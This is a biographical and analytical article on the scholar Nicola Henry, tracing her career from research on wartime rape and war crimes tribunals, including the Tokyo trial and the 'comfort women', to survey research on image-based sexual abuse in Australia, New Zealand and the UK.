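# Nicola Henry: a career from research on wartime rape to image-based abuse

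## Education, academic posts and current role

Nicola Henry is a socio-legal scholar and professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia. Socio-legal scholars study how law works in society, using interviews, surveys and other social science methods as well as legal texts. Henry is best known for her research on image-based abuse, which means taking, creating or sharing nude or sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. One of her recent studies concerns abuse involving images made or altered with artificial intelligence. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), the study surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and about one in 15 had experienced this kind of abuse since turning 18.

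Henry studied wartime rape before she turned to image-based abuse. Her first book, *War and Rape* (2011), is about mass rape in war and how the law treats the memory of it. Research on wartime rape covers sexual violence in armed conflict, how courts prosecute it, and how societies remember or deny it afterwards. Research on image-based abuse covers how many people experience it, who does it and why, what harm it causes, and how the law, the police and online platforms respond. Like many Australian services, Henry uses the term "victim-survivor" for a person who has experienced sexual violence or abuse.

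A biography on a podcast page, Talking Research's *Dr Nicola Henry*, places most of her research in three fields. The first is transitional and post-conflict justice, meaning how societies deal with atrocities after a war or regime ends. The second is rape law reform and primary prevention, which tries to stop sexual violence before it happens. The third is technology-facilitated sexual violence, meaning sexual violence and harassment that people carry out, aid or spread with digital technology. The second field was a stage between her work on war crimes and her work on intimate photographs, so the shift was more gradual than it looks.

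Her degrees and posts run as follows. Most of the dates come from her staff profile, RMIT University's *Nicola Henry*.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Bachelor of Arts, first-class honours | Not listed |
| 2000 | Master of Arts, political science | Not listed |
| 2005 | PhD, criminology | University of Melbourne |
| 2006–2016 | Coordinator of undergraduate subjects | University of Melbourne and La Trobe University |
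| July 2007 – March 2017 | Lecturer, then senior lecturer | La Trobe University |
| March 2017 – March 2021 | Vice-Chancellor's Principal Research Fellow | RMIT University |
| March 2021 – March 2025 | ARC Future Fellow | RMIT University |
| 2021 – present | Professor | RMIT University |

### Degrees and first teaching

Henry trained in political science before criminology. RMIT lists three degrees but names the university only for the doctorate, and it does not give the title of her doctoral thesis. The two earlier degrees may not be Australian. Henry grew up in New Zealand, and RMIT's *CCSRI Member Profile*, an interview from June 2023, describes her as living in Australia "over the past two decades". Taken literally, that would mean she arrived after her master's degree, but the phrase is too loose to be sure.

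RMIT credits her with nearly 30 years of research experience on gender-based violence. That count must have started around the time of her honours degree, about ten years before her first listed lectureship.

She was teaching by 2006, the year after her doctorate. An earlier version of her RMIT University staff profile, *Nicola Henry*, which was still online in June 2026, lists six undergraduate subjects she coordinated over the next ten years, in criminology at Melbourne and in crime, justice and legal studies at La Trobe. One was about gender and women in relation to crime, and another was about crimes against humanity. The other four dealt with the law more broadly: one with discrimination, one with legal practice, and two with how law bears on justice, rights and power.

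A "subject" here is a single course within a degree, and its coordinator is the academic responsible for its content, teaching and assessment. RMIT does not say which of the listed subjects belonged to which university, and it gives no job title for her time at Melbourne. Still, the list gives a fair idea of her socio-legal teaching, and only the subject on crimes against humanity is close to the war crimes she was writing about.

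### La Trobe University, 2007 to 2017

In July 2007 Henry became a lecturer at La Trobe, another university in Melbourne, where she stayed for almost ten years. RMIT says she worked in the Department of Social Inquiry, while her publisher, Routledge, places her in the School of Social Sciences. Routledge describes her main interest as the relationship between politics and law, and what we can learn from it about violence against women, trauma, collective memory and human rights.

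It is less clear when she rose from lecturer to senior lecturer, because RMIT gives one span of dates for both ranks. Routledge's biography accompanying *War and Rape* lists her as a lecturer, so she was probably promoted after the book appeared in 2011.

Henry's research also changed direction while she was at La Trobe. In the 2023 interview, she traced the change to a project about ten years earlier on technology-facilitated sexual violence with the criminologist Anastasia Powell, which led both of them to image-based abuse. By then she had spent about six years in an ordinary academic job, running subjects and teaching students. The research fellowships that followed gave her time to pursue work she had already begun.

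### Two research fellowships at RMIT

Henry moved to RMIT in March 2017 as a Vice-Chancellor's Principal Research Fellow (the vice-chancellor is the chief executive of an Australian university). The fellowship is RMIT's scheme for recruiting established researchers. The university advertises it internationally every year and, according to RMIT University's *Vice-Chancellor's Principal Research Fellows*, selects people for their track record and international recognition in one of its priority areas.

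RMIT University's *Position Description*, dated July 2026, describes a full-time, four-year post at Academic Level D, the rank of associate professor. People who already hold a continuing academic post at RMIT cannot apply. Fellows mainly plan and lead research. RMIT also expects them to win outside grants, supervise research students and build up a team, and they "may undertake" limited teaching. The 2017 terms may have differed in detail, but these fit Henry's case well, as she held the fellowship for exactly four years and Talking Research gives her rank during it as associate professor.

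Unlike a lecturer, who has to fit research around teaching during semester, a research-only academic has no regular classes. The university judges their work mainly by publications, grants and effects outside the university. A fellowship is less secure than a lectureship, which is often a continuing job, because it ends on a fixed date and the holder needs another position by then.

In 2019, about halfway through her RMIT fellowship, Henry applied to the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds much of the country's university research. The ARC awarded her a Future Fellowship, which began in March 2021, the month her RMIT funding ended.

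Future Fellowships are four-year awards for mid-career researchers who have shown that they can lead research. The scheme began with a commitment of A$844.1 million for up to 1,000 fellowships starting between 2009 and 2013 (Australian Research Council, 2022). The government had planned to end it there but extended it in the 2013–14 budget. Applicants compete for the fellowships, and other researchers assess their proposals. The Australian Research Council can make no more than 100 awards a year across the country.

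The money goes to the university rather than the fellow, and covers four years of salary at one of three levels. The Australian Research Council can add up to A$60,000 a year for staff, equipment, travel and fieldwork. According to a factsheet from the Australian Research Council (2025), one of the scheme's aims is for universities to recruit and keep such researchers "in continuing academic positions".

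The public grant record, *ARC Future Fellowships*, lists A$1,081,692 for Henry's fellowship, which ran from 20 March 2021 to 19 March 2025 and examined digital tools for detecting, preventing and responding to image-based abuse. If the cap on research costs of A$60,000 a year applied in her round, those costs were at most A$240,000, and at least A$840,000 of the grant was salary.

RMIT also dates her professorship from 2021, and for four years she used both "Professor" and "Future Fellow" as titles. Professor is her rank at the university and has no end date. She stopped being a Future Fellow when the grant that funded her time ended.

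Henry also supervised students while in a research-only post. RMIT University lists nine supervised projects with dates from May 2017 onwards, eight of them from before the Future Fellowship ended. Several are close to her own work, including one on sextortion (threatening to share someone's intimate images, usually to force them to do something or to pay) and one on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women's and gender-diverse people's experiences of image-based sexual abuse. Others are far from it, such as a study of women-only parks in Tehran.

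### Two research centres, or one

Talking Research and the 2023 interview list Henry in RMIT's Social and Global Studies Centre. Later pages list her in the Social Equity Research Centre, which RMIT launched in 2023 and officially opened in February 2024. At the time of the opening, she led Gender and Harm, one of the centre's four themes. In RMIT University's *Social Equity Research Centre launches at RMIT*, she described the theme as covering sexual violence, domestic and family violence, technology-facilitated abuse, sex workers' rights, leadership and prevention.

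The newer centre looks very much like the older one renamed. The old centre's web address now leads to RMIT University's Social Equity Research Centre (SERC), and the school's research page lists only two centres, SERC and the Centre for Urban Research. Henry's profile also places her 2017–2021 fellowship in SERC, which did not exist until two years after the fellowship ended, most likely because someone replaced the old name with the new one throughout.

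However, RMIT announced the Social Equity Research Centre as a new body and did not mention a predecessor. The evidence would look much the same if there had been a merger, or if a new centre had taken over some of the old one's members. The exact relationship between the two centres remains unconfirmed.

At some point Henry also became the centre's deputy director. The earlier version of her staff profile gives that title and describes her as a current Future Fellow. That version was still online in June 2026, fifteen months after the fellowship had ended, so it is poor evidence of her role at that time. By November 2026 the deputy director was Tania King, a social epidemiologist, according to the centre's staff page, RMIT University's *People*. King holds the same Vice-Chancellor's fellowship that brought Henry to RMIT. Henry's old theme has become Gender and Social Change, led by Gemma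 Hamilton and Melissa Laing, and the list of members does not include Henry. RMIT has given no date for the change.

### The current post

As of December 2026, Henry is Professor of Global and Language Studies at RMIT. The newest version of her profile is better evidence for this than any older page because it describes the Future Fellowship in the past tense, adds a student project from April 2026, and no longer lists the deputy directorship.

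Henry does not study languages, although her title may suggest that she does. It refers to Global and Language Studies, one of four teaching areas in RMIT University's School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, each led by an associate dean. The area includes RMIT's French and Spanish programs. Criminology and Justice Studies is a separate area, so Henry, who has a doctorate in criminology, now works outside her university's criminology department. A conference biography, ANZMH's *Nicola Henry*, lists her under the shorter title Professor of Global Studies, in the same school.

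She is also teaching again. The earlier profile described her as research-only and listed no subjects after 2016. The current one lists her as teaching Gender & International Justice (HUSO2256) in the second semester. Judging by its title, the course is closer to the subject of *War and Rape* than to her later research on digital abuse.

Henry leads two projects with funding from Google, a survey of image-based sexual abuse in ten countries and a study of AI-generated image-based sexual abuse. She is also working with La Trobe, her former employer, on a project to prevent sexual violence, which Leesa Hooker leads. She has been a member of RMIT's Centre for Cyber Security Research and Innovation since 2021.

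Outside the university, Henry sits on the expert advisory group of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, which can require the removal of intimate images shared without consent. She advised the regulator as it developed its image-based abuse portal and its online training for frontline workers who support women. She also regularly advises technology companies on their policies about sexual violence and harmful content.

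## Wartime rape, war crimes trials and collective memory

Henry's first book, *War and Rape: Law, Memory and Justice* (2011), may have grown out of her doctoral thesis. Its main concept is collective memory, the shared account of the past that a society keeps through trials, memorials, schooling and public debate. Henry thinks criminal courts greatly influence that account, and that for most of the twentieth century they used that influence badly when it came to rape.

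She bases her argument on four courts. At the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg (1945–46), the Allies tried the leaders of Nazi Germany. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East, usually called the Tokyo trial (1946–48), tried the leaders of the Japanese empire. The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the war in Bosnia, and a similar tribunal for Rwanda in 1994, after the genocide there.

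### The argument of *War and Rape*

Henry's *War and Rape* begins with the judgment of 22 February 2001 in which the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted three Bosnian Serbs of crimes against Muslim women and girls in the Foča region of Bosnia. The tribunal sentenced Dragan Kunarac to 28 years in prison, Radomir Kovač to 20 and Zoran Vuković to 12. Kunarac took girls to houses where he and other soldiers raped them. Kovač kept four girls in his apartment and sold one of them, a 12-year-old who was never seen again.

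Henry sees the judgment as a contribution to collective memory as well as a verdict. Prosecutors choose which crimes to charge, and judges decide which charges the evidence proves. Journalists and historians can cite the published findings for decades, but they have no such findings for crimes that nobody charged. This is what she means by calling law a "powerful arbiter of memory". For instance, the judges found only one rape by Vuković proved beyond reasonable doubt, so the judgment holds him responsible for one.

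Prosecutors at Nuremberg submitted evidence of rape but never charged anyone with it. Neither the Nuremberg nor the Tokyo charter named rape as a war crime or a crime against humanity. In a 2013 review of *War and Rape*, Rasa Balockaite highlights one of Henry's explanations, that rape was a kind of "blasphemy" in heroic stories about the war.

The two tribunals of the 1990s broke with this. Survivors testified about rape before international judges, who handed down convictions. In 1998 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor, in the first international ruling that sexual violence could be an act of genocide.

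The rules of evidence had changed too. Engle (2005), in *Feminism and Its (DIS)contents*, reprints the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule on sexual assault, under which a victim's account needs no independent evidence to support it. Defence lawyers may not bring up the victim's sexual history, or argue that a woman consented if she was in detention or had reason to fear violence against herself or someone else.

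Henry finally argues that even these courts left out a great deal. For example, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first defendant, Duško Tadić, originally faced rape charges, but prosecutors dropped them when the woman due to testify, known as Witness F, withdrew.

Women who did testify could have their credibility challenged whether or not they seemed traumatised. Anupa Aryal, in *Nicola Henry, War and Rape*, describes two examples from the fifth chapter of Henry's book. In the trial of Anto Furundžija, the argument against a witness was that post-traumatic stress disorder had made her memory unreliable. In the Foča trial, defence lawyers said that witnesses were not credible because they showed no sign of trauma.

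The tactic failed in both trials, since the judges convicted. The convictions weaken Henry's point but don't refute it. The women had to endure an attack on their sanity or their honesty, but the official record largely reflects their version of events.

### The Tokyo trial and the "comfort women"

"Comfort women" translates a Japanese euphemism for the women and girls whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery between 1932 and 1945. They numbered in the tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Most came from Korea, and others from China, the Philippines, Indonesia, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Henry's article about them, *Memory of an Injustice* (*Asian Studies Review*, 2013), is the best place to see her argument applied to a single case.

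The Allies held volumes of evidence on how the Japanese military had set up and run its "comfort stations". The United Nations War Crimes Commission, an Allied body, listed 32 war crimes, with rape fifth and the abduction of women and girls for "enforced prostitution" sixth. According to Henry's *War and Rape*, the two crimes had already held the same places on a list that a commission drew up in 1919, after the First World War.

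Hardly any of this evidence reached the courtroom. The tribunal tried 28 political and military leaders, mainly for waging an aggressive war. No rape victim testified, and sexual slavery barely came up.

The charter did not list rape, but the indictment did. Prosecutors relied on the Hague Convention of 1907 and the Geneva Convention of 1929 to charge defendants over the Japanese army's crimes in Nanjing. Witnesses described six weeks of atrocities against women and girls in the city, and Henry credits the trial with making those crimes known to the world. Nobody faced charges over the comfort stations or the 1944 mass rape of about 100 women in Mapanique, in the Philippines.

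Henry gives several reasons why prosecutors charged one and not the other. The court concentrated on the defendants and on crimes against the victor nations, and it ranked victims by nationality, race, class and gender. People at the time also thought of wartime rape as inevitable and unspeakable, looked down on prostitutes, and considered the subject private. She also cites Yuki Tanaka, who suspects that the Allies wanted to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. American soldiers in occupied Japan visited organised brothels for almost a year, until General MacArthur closed them in 1946.

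The Nanjing charges count against the explanations that rape was simply too unspeakable or too private for the court. Nationality is a better explanation, since China was one of the Allies, while Korea had been a Japanese colony. In a separate trial in Batavia, now Jakarta, a Dutch court convicted Japanese officers of the "forced prostitution" of 35 Dutch women, so Allied lawyers could evidently prosecute this crime when the victims were from their own country. Nationality explains Mapanique less well, because the Philippines had a judge at Tokyo.

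Later memory of the comfort women is a separate question from what the Allies knew and what they charged. The women were never completely forgotten, although Picart's *Attempting to Go Beyond Forgetting* describes the trial's legacy as one of "collective forgetting". Books about them were on sale in Japan by the mid-1970s. The issue was widely publicized in South Korea from 1991, as the country was becoming a democracy. In August 1993 the Japanese government acknowledged that its military had been involved in running the comfort stations, and that recruiters had taken many of the women against their will.

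In December 2000, women's organisations from across Asia held their own tribunal, the Women's International War Crimes Tribunal. Sixty-four survivors from nine countries took part. The tribunal had no power to punish anyone, but it declared the Tokyo trial incomplete. Henry believes it helped to change the collective memory of the comfort women.

Henry titles her chapter on Nuremberg and Tokyo "A history of silence". "Silence" is a good description of how the charges treated the comfort women, but not of Nanjing, where rape was in the indictment, the evidence and later the history books. "Selection" would be more accurate, and it is close to Henry's statement in her introduction that law "shapes, selects and institutionalizes" the way people remember.

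The case also suggests that she gives courts slightly too much weight. Activists, survivors and political change in South Korea did most to revive the memory of the comfort women, and courts with the power to punish played little part.

### The impossibility of bearing witness

In *Impossibility of Bearing Witness*, an article in *Violence Against Women*, Henry (2010) questions the idea that disclosure in court is therapeutic. Supporters of war crimes trials often expect that speaking in public after years of silence, and having the court acknowledge what happened to her, will help a survivor recover. Henry does agree, however, that survivors need acknowledgement and justice, and that testimony has helped to establish rape as a serious human rights violation.

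One reason is that she thinks language can only partly convey an experience like this. The other two concern courts. She argues that a trial appropriates the witness's trauma, meaning that other people take it over for their own ends. A prosecutor needs the facts that prove the charge, such as who the man was, where it happened and how he forced her. A survivor may care most about a dead child or the years that followed, but neither is likely to be an element of the crime.

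She also argues that law cannot accommodate traumatic experience. Lawyers test a witness by looking for gaps and contradictions, and an honest memory of a traumatic event may contain many of both. In Aryal's summary of Henry's argument, witnesses have to carve their stories into fragments, which lose some of their meaning.

"Impossibility" is a strong word, since the women in the Foča trial did bear witness in the ordinary sense, and three men went to prison. Henry's claim makes more sense as the narrower one that a witness can establish that something happened, but a courtroom is a poor place to convey what it was like or to start recovering from it.

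Nowrojee (2003) drew on the accounts of Rwandan rape victims, including some who had testified at the Rwanda tribunal, and found deep disappointment. The women complained that they got little information or follow-up. Prosecutors had not fully explained the risks of testifying. Most of these are management problems that a better-run court could fix, rather than problems built into trials.

The International Criminal Court, the permanent court that followed the two tribunals, was partly an attempt to do so. According to the Carnegie Council, its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, protects victims' safety and privacy and requires fair representation of women among the court's staff. Seven of the court's first eighteen judges were women. Victims can also make submissions to the judges and claim compensation, which they could not do at the earlier tribunals.

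Henry's objection is harder to meet with reforms of this kind because it concerns the purpose of a criminal trial, which is to decide whether the defendant is guilty. The clearest counter-example comes from civil law. *Transmitting Knowledge and Gaining Recognition*, a study of compensation lawsuits that Chinese "comfort women" brought in the 1990s and 2000s, argues that the survivors and their lawyers used the courtroom to pass on knowledge and win legal recognition. A survivor who brings a civil suit can put her own case, whereas in a criminal trial she is usually a witness. This suggests that the problem Henry identified belongs more to criminal procedure than to law in general.

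Promising survivors that a trial will heal them may also do some harm. Anders (2017) argues that the promise can reduce women to their status as victims and tends to obscure male victims.

### The fixation on wartime rape

By the time *War and Rape* appeared, some feminist scholars had begun to worry that wartime rape was getting too much attention, or the wrong kind. The legal scholar Janet Halley warned that people could use the special "badness" of wartime rape to advance other aims. The historian Atina Grossmann wrote that for German women at the end of the Second World War, rape was not the worst of their experiences.

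Henry conceded in the book's introduction that writing only about sexual violence might make her "guilty of some or all" of the faults these critics described. She was more bothered by the ranking of suffering. Politicians had long called rape the worst of crimes while doing very little about it. But she feared that arguing over whether it was the worst could lead to complacency and make rape look once again like an inevitable by-product of war.

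She returned to the dispute in *The Fixation on Wartime Rape*, an article in *Social & Legal Studies*. There she describes a disagreement between feminist campaigners, who wanted international criminal law to name wartime rape explicitly as a grave crime, and postmodernist feminists, who doubted that fixating on sexual violence against women was desirable. Henry sides with neither. She argues that the controversy has obscured the practical problems of prosecuting rape, reinforced hierarchies that rank some rapes above others, and further marginalized victims' experiences.

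Karen Engle, a law professor at the University of Texas, is much less neutral. Her 2005 article described how feminists had influenced the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, rules of evidence and indictments, with more success than many of them had expected. She thinks this success had drawbacks. According to Pinto's *Of sex and war* (2021), Engle argued there that criminalising wartime rape reified ethnic differences and diminished women's agency.

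The rules on consent show how that could happen. In *Feminist Legacies* (2016), Engle objects to legal rules that presume a lack of consent in most conflict situations. A court that starts from this presumption is unlikely to accept that a Muslim woman chose a relationship with a Serb man. It also treats the two groups as natural enemies, although the Balkans had not always been divided in that way. The rules were meant to spare rape victims a humiliating cross-examination, which remains a sensible aim despite Engle's objection.

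By 2020 Engle had widened her criticism. In *The Grip of Sexual Violence in Conflict*, she describes what she calls the "common sense" of international institutions: sexual violence is the worst crime of war, it harms people largely through shame, individual male monsters commit it, its victims are innocent and mainly female, and criminal punishment is the best remedy. She argues that this consensus displaced other feminist causes, including opposition to war itself, and that trials of individuals draw attention away from bystanders, people who profited, and the reasons the war began.

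Some evidence suggests that attention to one kind of rape hides others. In eastern Congo, notorious for rape by armed groups, household surveys point to very high levels of sexual violence by husbands and partners. The Disorder of Things' *The Preventing Sexual Violence Initiative and Its Critics* (2015) gives an estimate of more than 400,000 incidents of partner violence over women's lifetimes in the Kivu regions alone. Ramji-Nogales (2011) makes a related point about refugees in *Questioning Hierarchies of Harm*. International criminal law gives priority to crimes that form part of a plan or pattern, so equally serious but opportunistic attacks on displaced women tend to fall outside it. Neither finding shows that prosecutions caused the neglect, since few courts had paid these women much attention before.

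Defenders of prosecution point out that there was almost no international case law on rape before the 1990s, and that later judgments treated it as torture, a crime against humanity and an act of genocide. Engle herself quotes the lawyer Kelly Askin, who called the tribunals' decisions "a useful precedent (nonbinding but highly authoritative)". In 2002, Human Rights Watch saw the International Criminal Court as a potentially powerful instrument for protecting women's rights.

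The gains have been less secure than this suggests. In June 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose conviction would have been its first final one for sexual violence.

Much of this dispute is about priorities. Engle can accept that the precedents exist and still think they absorbed effort that feminists should have spent elsewhere. It is easier to object that there are too many trials, or too much faith in them, now that some have taken place. Henry's history of the Tokyo trial is a good argument for the other side. Prosecutors there had the evidence and did not use it, and the women waited almost half a century for an official acknowledgement. Many died before it came.

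### Reviews of the book

Joanna Bourke, a historian whose work on rape Henry cites, called the book "erudite and powerfully argued" in *Gender & Development*, and Routledge uses the quote to promote it. Balockaite recommended the book to readers interested in gender, war, law or collective memory.

Aryal, a human rights advocate, admired Henry's close reading of trial transcripts but made two complaints. One is that Henry, like the tribunals, disregards male victims. This is only partly fair, because although Henry concentrates on women, her introduction mentions the sexual abuse of male prisoners at Abu Ghraib and says that men have suffered horrific sexual violence in many other wars. The Yugoslavia tribunal also dealt with sexual violence against men in its first trial.

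Aryal's other, more serious complaint is that Henry shows at length how the courts failed rape victims but does not explain what kind of trial or procedure would have served them better. A reader who accepts that the limits of law are "inherent" might reasonably ask what else to try. Henry later took up that question in *Rape Justice: Beyond the Criminal Law*, a collection she co-edited in 2015, and then in her research on online abuse.

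## From online sexual violence to image-based abuse

Henry's research on image-based abuse came out of a much broader project with Anastasia Powell, a criminologist at RMIT. The Australian Research Council funded them to study technology-facilitated sexual violence as a whole. They asked about online sexual harassment, stalking by partners and gender-based hate speech, as well as intimate images.

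Images kept coming up in their interviews, according to RMIT University. They were also common in the survey results. Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) report in *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’* that about one in ten Australians surveyed in 2014 said someone had shared a nude or semi-nude image of them without permission. About as many said someone had taken such an image or threatened to post one.

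Image-based abuse is a narrower subject than technology-facilitated sexual violence, which also includes acts without images, such as rape threats by text message. But not all image-based abuse involves digital technology. Before the internet, some perpetrators put intimate photographs on street posters or in letterboxes.

### What "revenge porn" leaves out

"Revenge porn" began as a media term, and people usually take it to mean posting nude pictures of a former partner to get even. Henry, Powell and Flynn objected that the term assumes a motive and treats the pictures as pornography. The term also covers only sharing, while their own definition includes taking images and making threats, whatever the motive.

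The term "revenge pornography" does not fit every sexual image created without consent. A stranger who hides a camera in a bathroom creates such an image, but he has no past relationship to take revenge for and may never show anyone the recording. Both "revenge" and "pornography" seem odd words for another case that Henry and colleagues cite, in which a nurse in New South Wales photographed the genitals of a patient under anaesthetic. The patient suspected that the nurse wanted to ridicule her body size.

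Threats are a bigger gap in the term "revenge porn", because many perpetrators never carry them out. Henry, Flynn and Powell (2019), in *Image-based sexual abuse*, cite an American sextortion survey of 1,631 people aged 18 to 25. Perpetrators had shared sexual images in only about 30% of cases. In most of the others, no images were online, but the victims had spent weeks or years afraid that the perpetrator would post them.

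A violent partner can use the same threat to stop a woman from leaving, reporting him to the police or seeking an intervention order (a court order restraining an abuser). He wants control, and he would lose some of it if he published the picture.

These distinctions matter in law. The offence that England and Wales introduced in 2015 required prosecutors to prove intent to cause distress, and it did not cover threats. A man who shared his girlfriend's pictures for money, or to impress his friends, could argue that he never meant to upset her.

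A drawback of the wider definition is that it puts a single covert photograph in the same category as months of blackmail and produces much larger numbers. In the 2016 survey described below, 23% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based abuse, but only 11% said someone had shared an image. Partners or ex-partners were responsible for 30% of the sharing reported by the youngest respondents and 40% of that reported by the oldest. These figures suggest that something like revenge porn had happened to perhaps 3 or 4% of the sample, so the 23% figure should be quoted with an explanation of what it includes.

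### Who introduced which term

RMIT's *Research tackles image-based abuse and instigates legislative reform* credits Henry and her team with introducing the term "image-based abuse". The earliest use the team cites is by Powell, in a *Sydney Morning Herald* article of 5 October 2015. Henry, Powell and Flynn cite that article for both "image-based abuse" and "image-based sexual abuse", so the citation does not show which of the two terms Powell used.

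Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, law professors in Britain, developed the term "image-based sexual abuse". They first used it publicly in November 2015, in evidence to the Scottish Parliament's Justice Committee. McGlynn expanded on the idea in a lecture at Monash University in Melbourne in February 2016, and the pair published a journal article on it in 2017. According to the University of Birmingham, they thought the new term better described the nature and harms of the abuse.

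The two teams therefore went public within about two months of each other. RMIT's credit is fair for the shorter term, if "team" includes Powell, but it should not extend to the longer one. In their 2017 report, Henry and her co-authors themselves placed McGlynn and Rackley "at the forefront" of changing the language.

By 2019 Henry was also using the longer term and citing them for it, while the eSafety Commissioner kept the shorter one. The titles of Henry's grants were slower to change, and both projects that funded her 2016 and 2019 surveys had "Revenge Pornography" in their titles.

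### The co-authors and their books

Powell, Henry's most regular co-author, took her doctorate in criminology at the University of Melbourne, as Henry had a few years earlier. West Virginia University's *Nicola Henry, Ph.D* lists three books they produced together before 2020. They edited *Preventing Sexual Violence* (2014), a collection on how to overcome a "rape culture", and then, with Asher Flynn, *Rape Justice* (2015). They wrote the third, *Sexual Violence in a Digital Age* (2017), as part of their technology project.

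Flynn is a criminologist at Monash. Monash's record of the first survey report by Henry, Powell and Flynn, *Not just revenge pornography* (2017), lists Flynn as the project's lead investigator. In December 2017, Flynn and Henry presented their findings in a webinar for 1800RESPECT, the national counselling service for sexual assault and domestic violence (*More than “Revenge Pornography”*, 2017).

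Henry led the next project from August 2017 to June 2020. McGlynn, a professor of law at Durham University in England, joined it, as did Rackley and Nicola Gavey of the University of Auckland. The project's main product was a book by Henry, McGlynn, Flynn, Powell, the psychologist Adrian Scott of Goldsmiths, University of London, and Kelly Johnson of Durham. The book, *Image-based sexual abuse* (Flynn, Henry and colleagues, 2020), examines the causes and consequences of the abuse, with chapters on victim-survivors' experiences, the harms, and "the missing culture of consent".

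### The 2016 survey

For their first survey devoted to image-based abuse, Henry, Powell and Flynn questioned 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49, recruited through Research Now, a company that keeps a panel of people willing to answer online surveys. They asked whether anyone had taken, shared or threatened to share images in which the respondent was nude, showering, bathing or having sex, or in which their breasts or genitals were visible. They also asked women about photographs taken up their skirts or down their tops.

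About 23% of respondents had experienced at least one form of abuse, which the team rounded to one in five. The true figure may be higher, because people can't report photographs they don't know about.

| Survey | Respondents | Image taken | Image shared | Threat to share | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,956 Australians aged 18–54 | 10.7% | 10% | 9.6% | Not given |
| 2016 | 4,274 Australians aged 16–49 | 20.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
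| 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16–64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | 33.2% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 37.7% |

Some groups reported far more abuse than others. The rate was 50% among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents, and 56% among people who needed help with daily activities, movement or communication. It was 36% among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 21% among heterosexual respondents.

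Threats were the least common form of abuse but appeared to do the most harm. Of the people who had been threatened, 80% had scores consistent with moderate to severe depression or anxiety on a standard ten-question test of distress, compared with 75% of those whose images had been shared and 67% of those whose images had been taken. A survey like this can't show that the abuse caused the distress, but the order is what one would expect if it had.

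The team also asked about blame. Four in five respondents thought that sharing a nude image without permission should be a crime, yet 70% agreed that people "should know better" than to take nude selfies at all. Abuse was more common among people who had voluntarily sent a nude selfie (37%), but 10% of those who never had were also abused.

### Men, women and the 2019 survey

In 2016, 22% of women and 24% of men reported abuse. Henry and her co-authors acknowledged that these similar rates fit poorly with the field's view of image-based abuse as part of men's violence against women. They called on researchers to "look beyond a gender analysis" and pay more attention to disability, race and sexuality.

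The next year, Henry, Flynn and Powell surveyed 4,122 people with the Social Research Centre for the eSafety Commissioner, using a sample meant to represent the whole population. The overall rate for sharing was again 11%, but among adults it was 15% for women and 7% for men, which complicated the earlier finding. This survey is the better evidence on sharing, because volunteers on a commercial panel may differ from other people in ways that researchers can't correct for.

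In 2019 the team extended its survey to New Zealand and the UK, again using a commercial panel. Respondents answered 30 questions about their experiences since the age of 16, ten each about taking, sharing and threats. Powell, Scott and colleagues reported in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse* that 37.7% had experienced at least one form of abuse. That is closer to two in five than to the "one in three" that RMIT usually quotes, although the figure for Australia alone was 35.2%. RMIT's 2023 interview with Henry also gives the rate for threats as almost one in ten, but the published figure is almost one in five.

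Men and women again reported similar overall rates, but their experiences differed. When the team asked about each person's most significant experience, 77% of women named a male perpetrator. Women were also more likely to report that the same person had tried to control them (22%, against 15% of men), had physically harmed them (10% against 6%) or had made them fear for their safety (12% against 5%). These numbers fit well with Powell and colleagues' conclusion that the abuse is most gendered where it overlaps with partner violence. However, their remark that men were most likely to be victims of other men doesn't fit their own count, in which 50% of the men named a female perpetrator and 43% a male one.

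Victims and perpetrators were often the same people. After adjusting for age, sexuality and other differences, respondents who had taken an intimate image of someone else without consent had about three times the odds of being victims themselves. This could mean that some groups of friends share such images freely, putting everyone in the group at risk.

### Why one in five became one in three

RMIT presented the 2019 results as a rise in a news release, *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* (2020). It reported that one in three Australians had been affected, compared with one in five in 2016, and that the share who admitted abusing someone else had risen from one in ten to one in six.

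The wider age range doesn't explain the increase. Older people report less of this abuse. In 2016 the rate was 31% among teenagers and 18% among people in their forties, so adding people aged 50 to 64 should have lowered the 2019 figure, as should leaving out anything that happened before the age of 16. The two extra countries don't explain the increase either, since the rate for Australia alone was 35%.

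By a rough calculation, the make-up of the samples explains about a quarter of the Australian rise. In 2019, 22% of respondents across the three countries needed help with movement or communication. The percentages published for 2016 imply that only about 13% of that sample needed comparable help. If the proportion had been the same in 2016 as in 2019, the overall rate in the 2016 survey would have been about 26% instead of 23%.

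Differences in the questions could explain more. The team based the 2019 questionnaire on the one from 2016, but people tend to remember more when they work through a long list of specific situations. The earlier surveys show how much the questions can affect the answers. Between 2014 and 2016, the share of people reporting that someone had taken an image of them nearly doubled, while the figures for sharing and threats hardly changed. The switch from a general question to a detailed one is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in covert photography.

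Both surveys asked about experiences over many years, and such totals usually change slowly. For the Australian rate to rise from 23% to 35% in three years, about one in six previously unaffected people would have had to become victims or discover that they already were. That is possible, but would be remarkably fast. The team had also changed panel companies, from Research Now to Qualtrics. Image-based abuse probably did increase between 2016 and 2019, but the gap between the two surveys is a poor measure of how much.

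### The 75 interviews

The team also interviewed 75 victim-survivors in the three countries. Interviews with volunteers can show how abuse affects people and what happens when they ask for help, but not how common it is. RMIT lists depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts among the harms the interviewees described.

Henry has said that the participants had very different experiences, but many "didn't know that there was anything that could be done". Few had gone to the police. Those who did had "terrible experiences", she said, because officers blamed them or played down what had happened. Wartime rape survivors had given her similar reasons to doubt the courts, but most of these participants never got as far as a trial.

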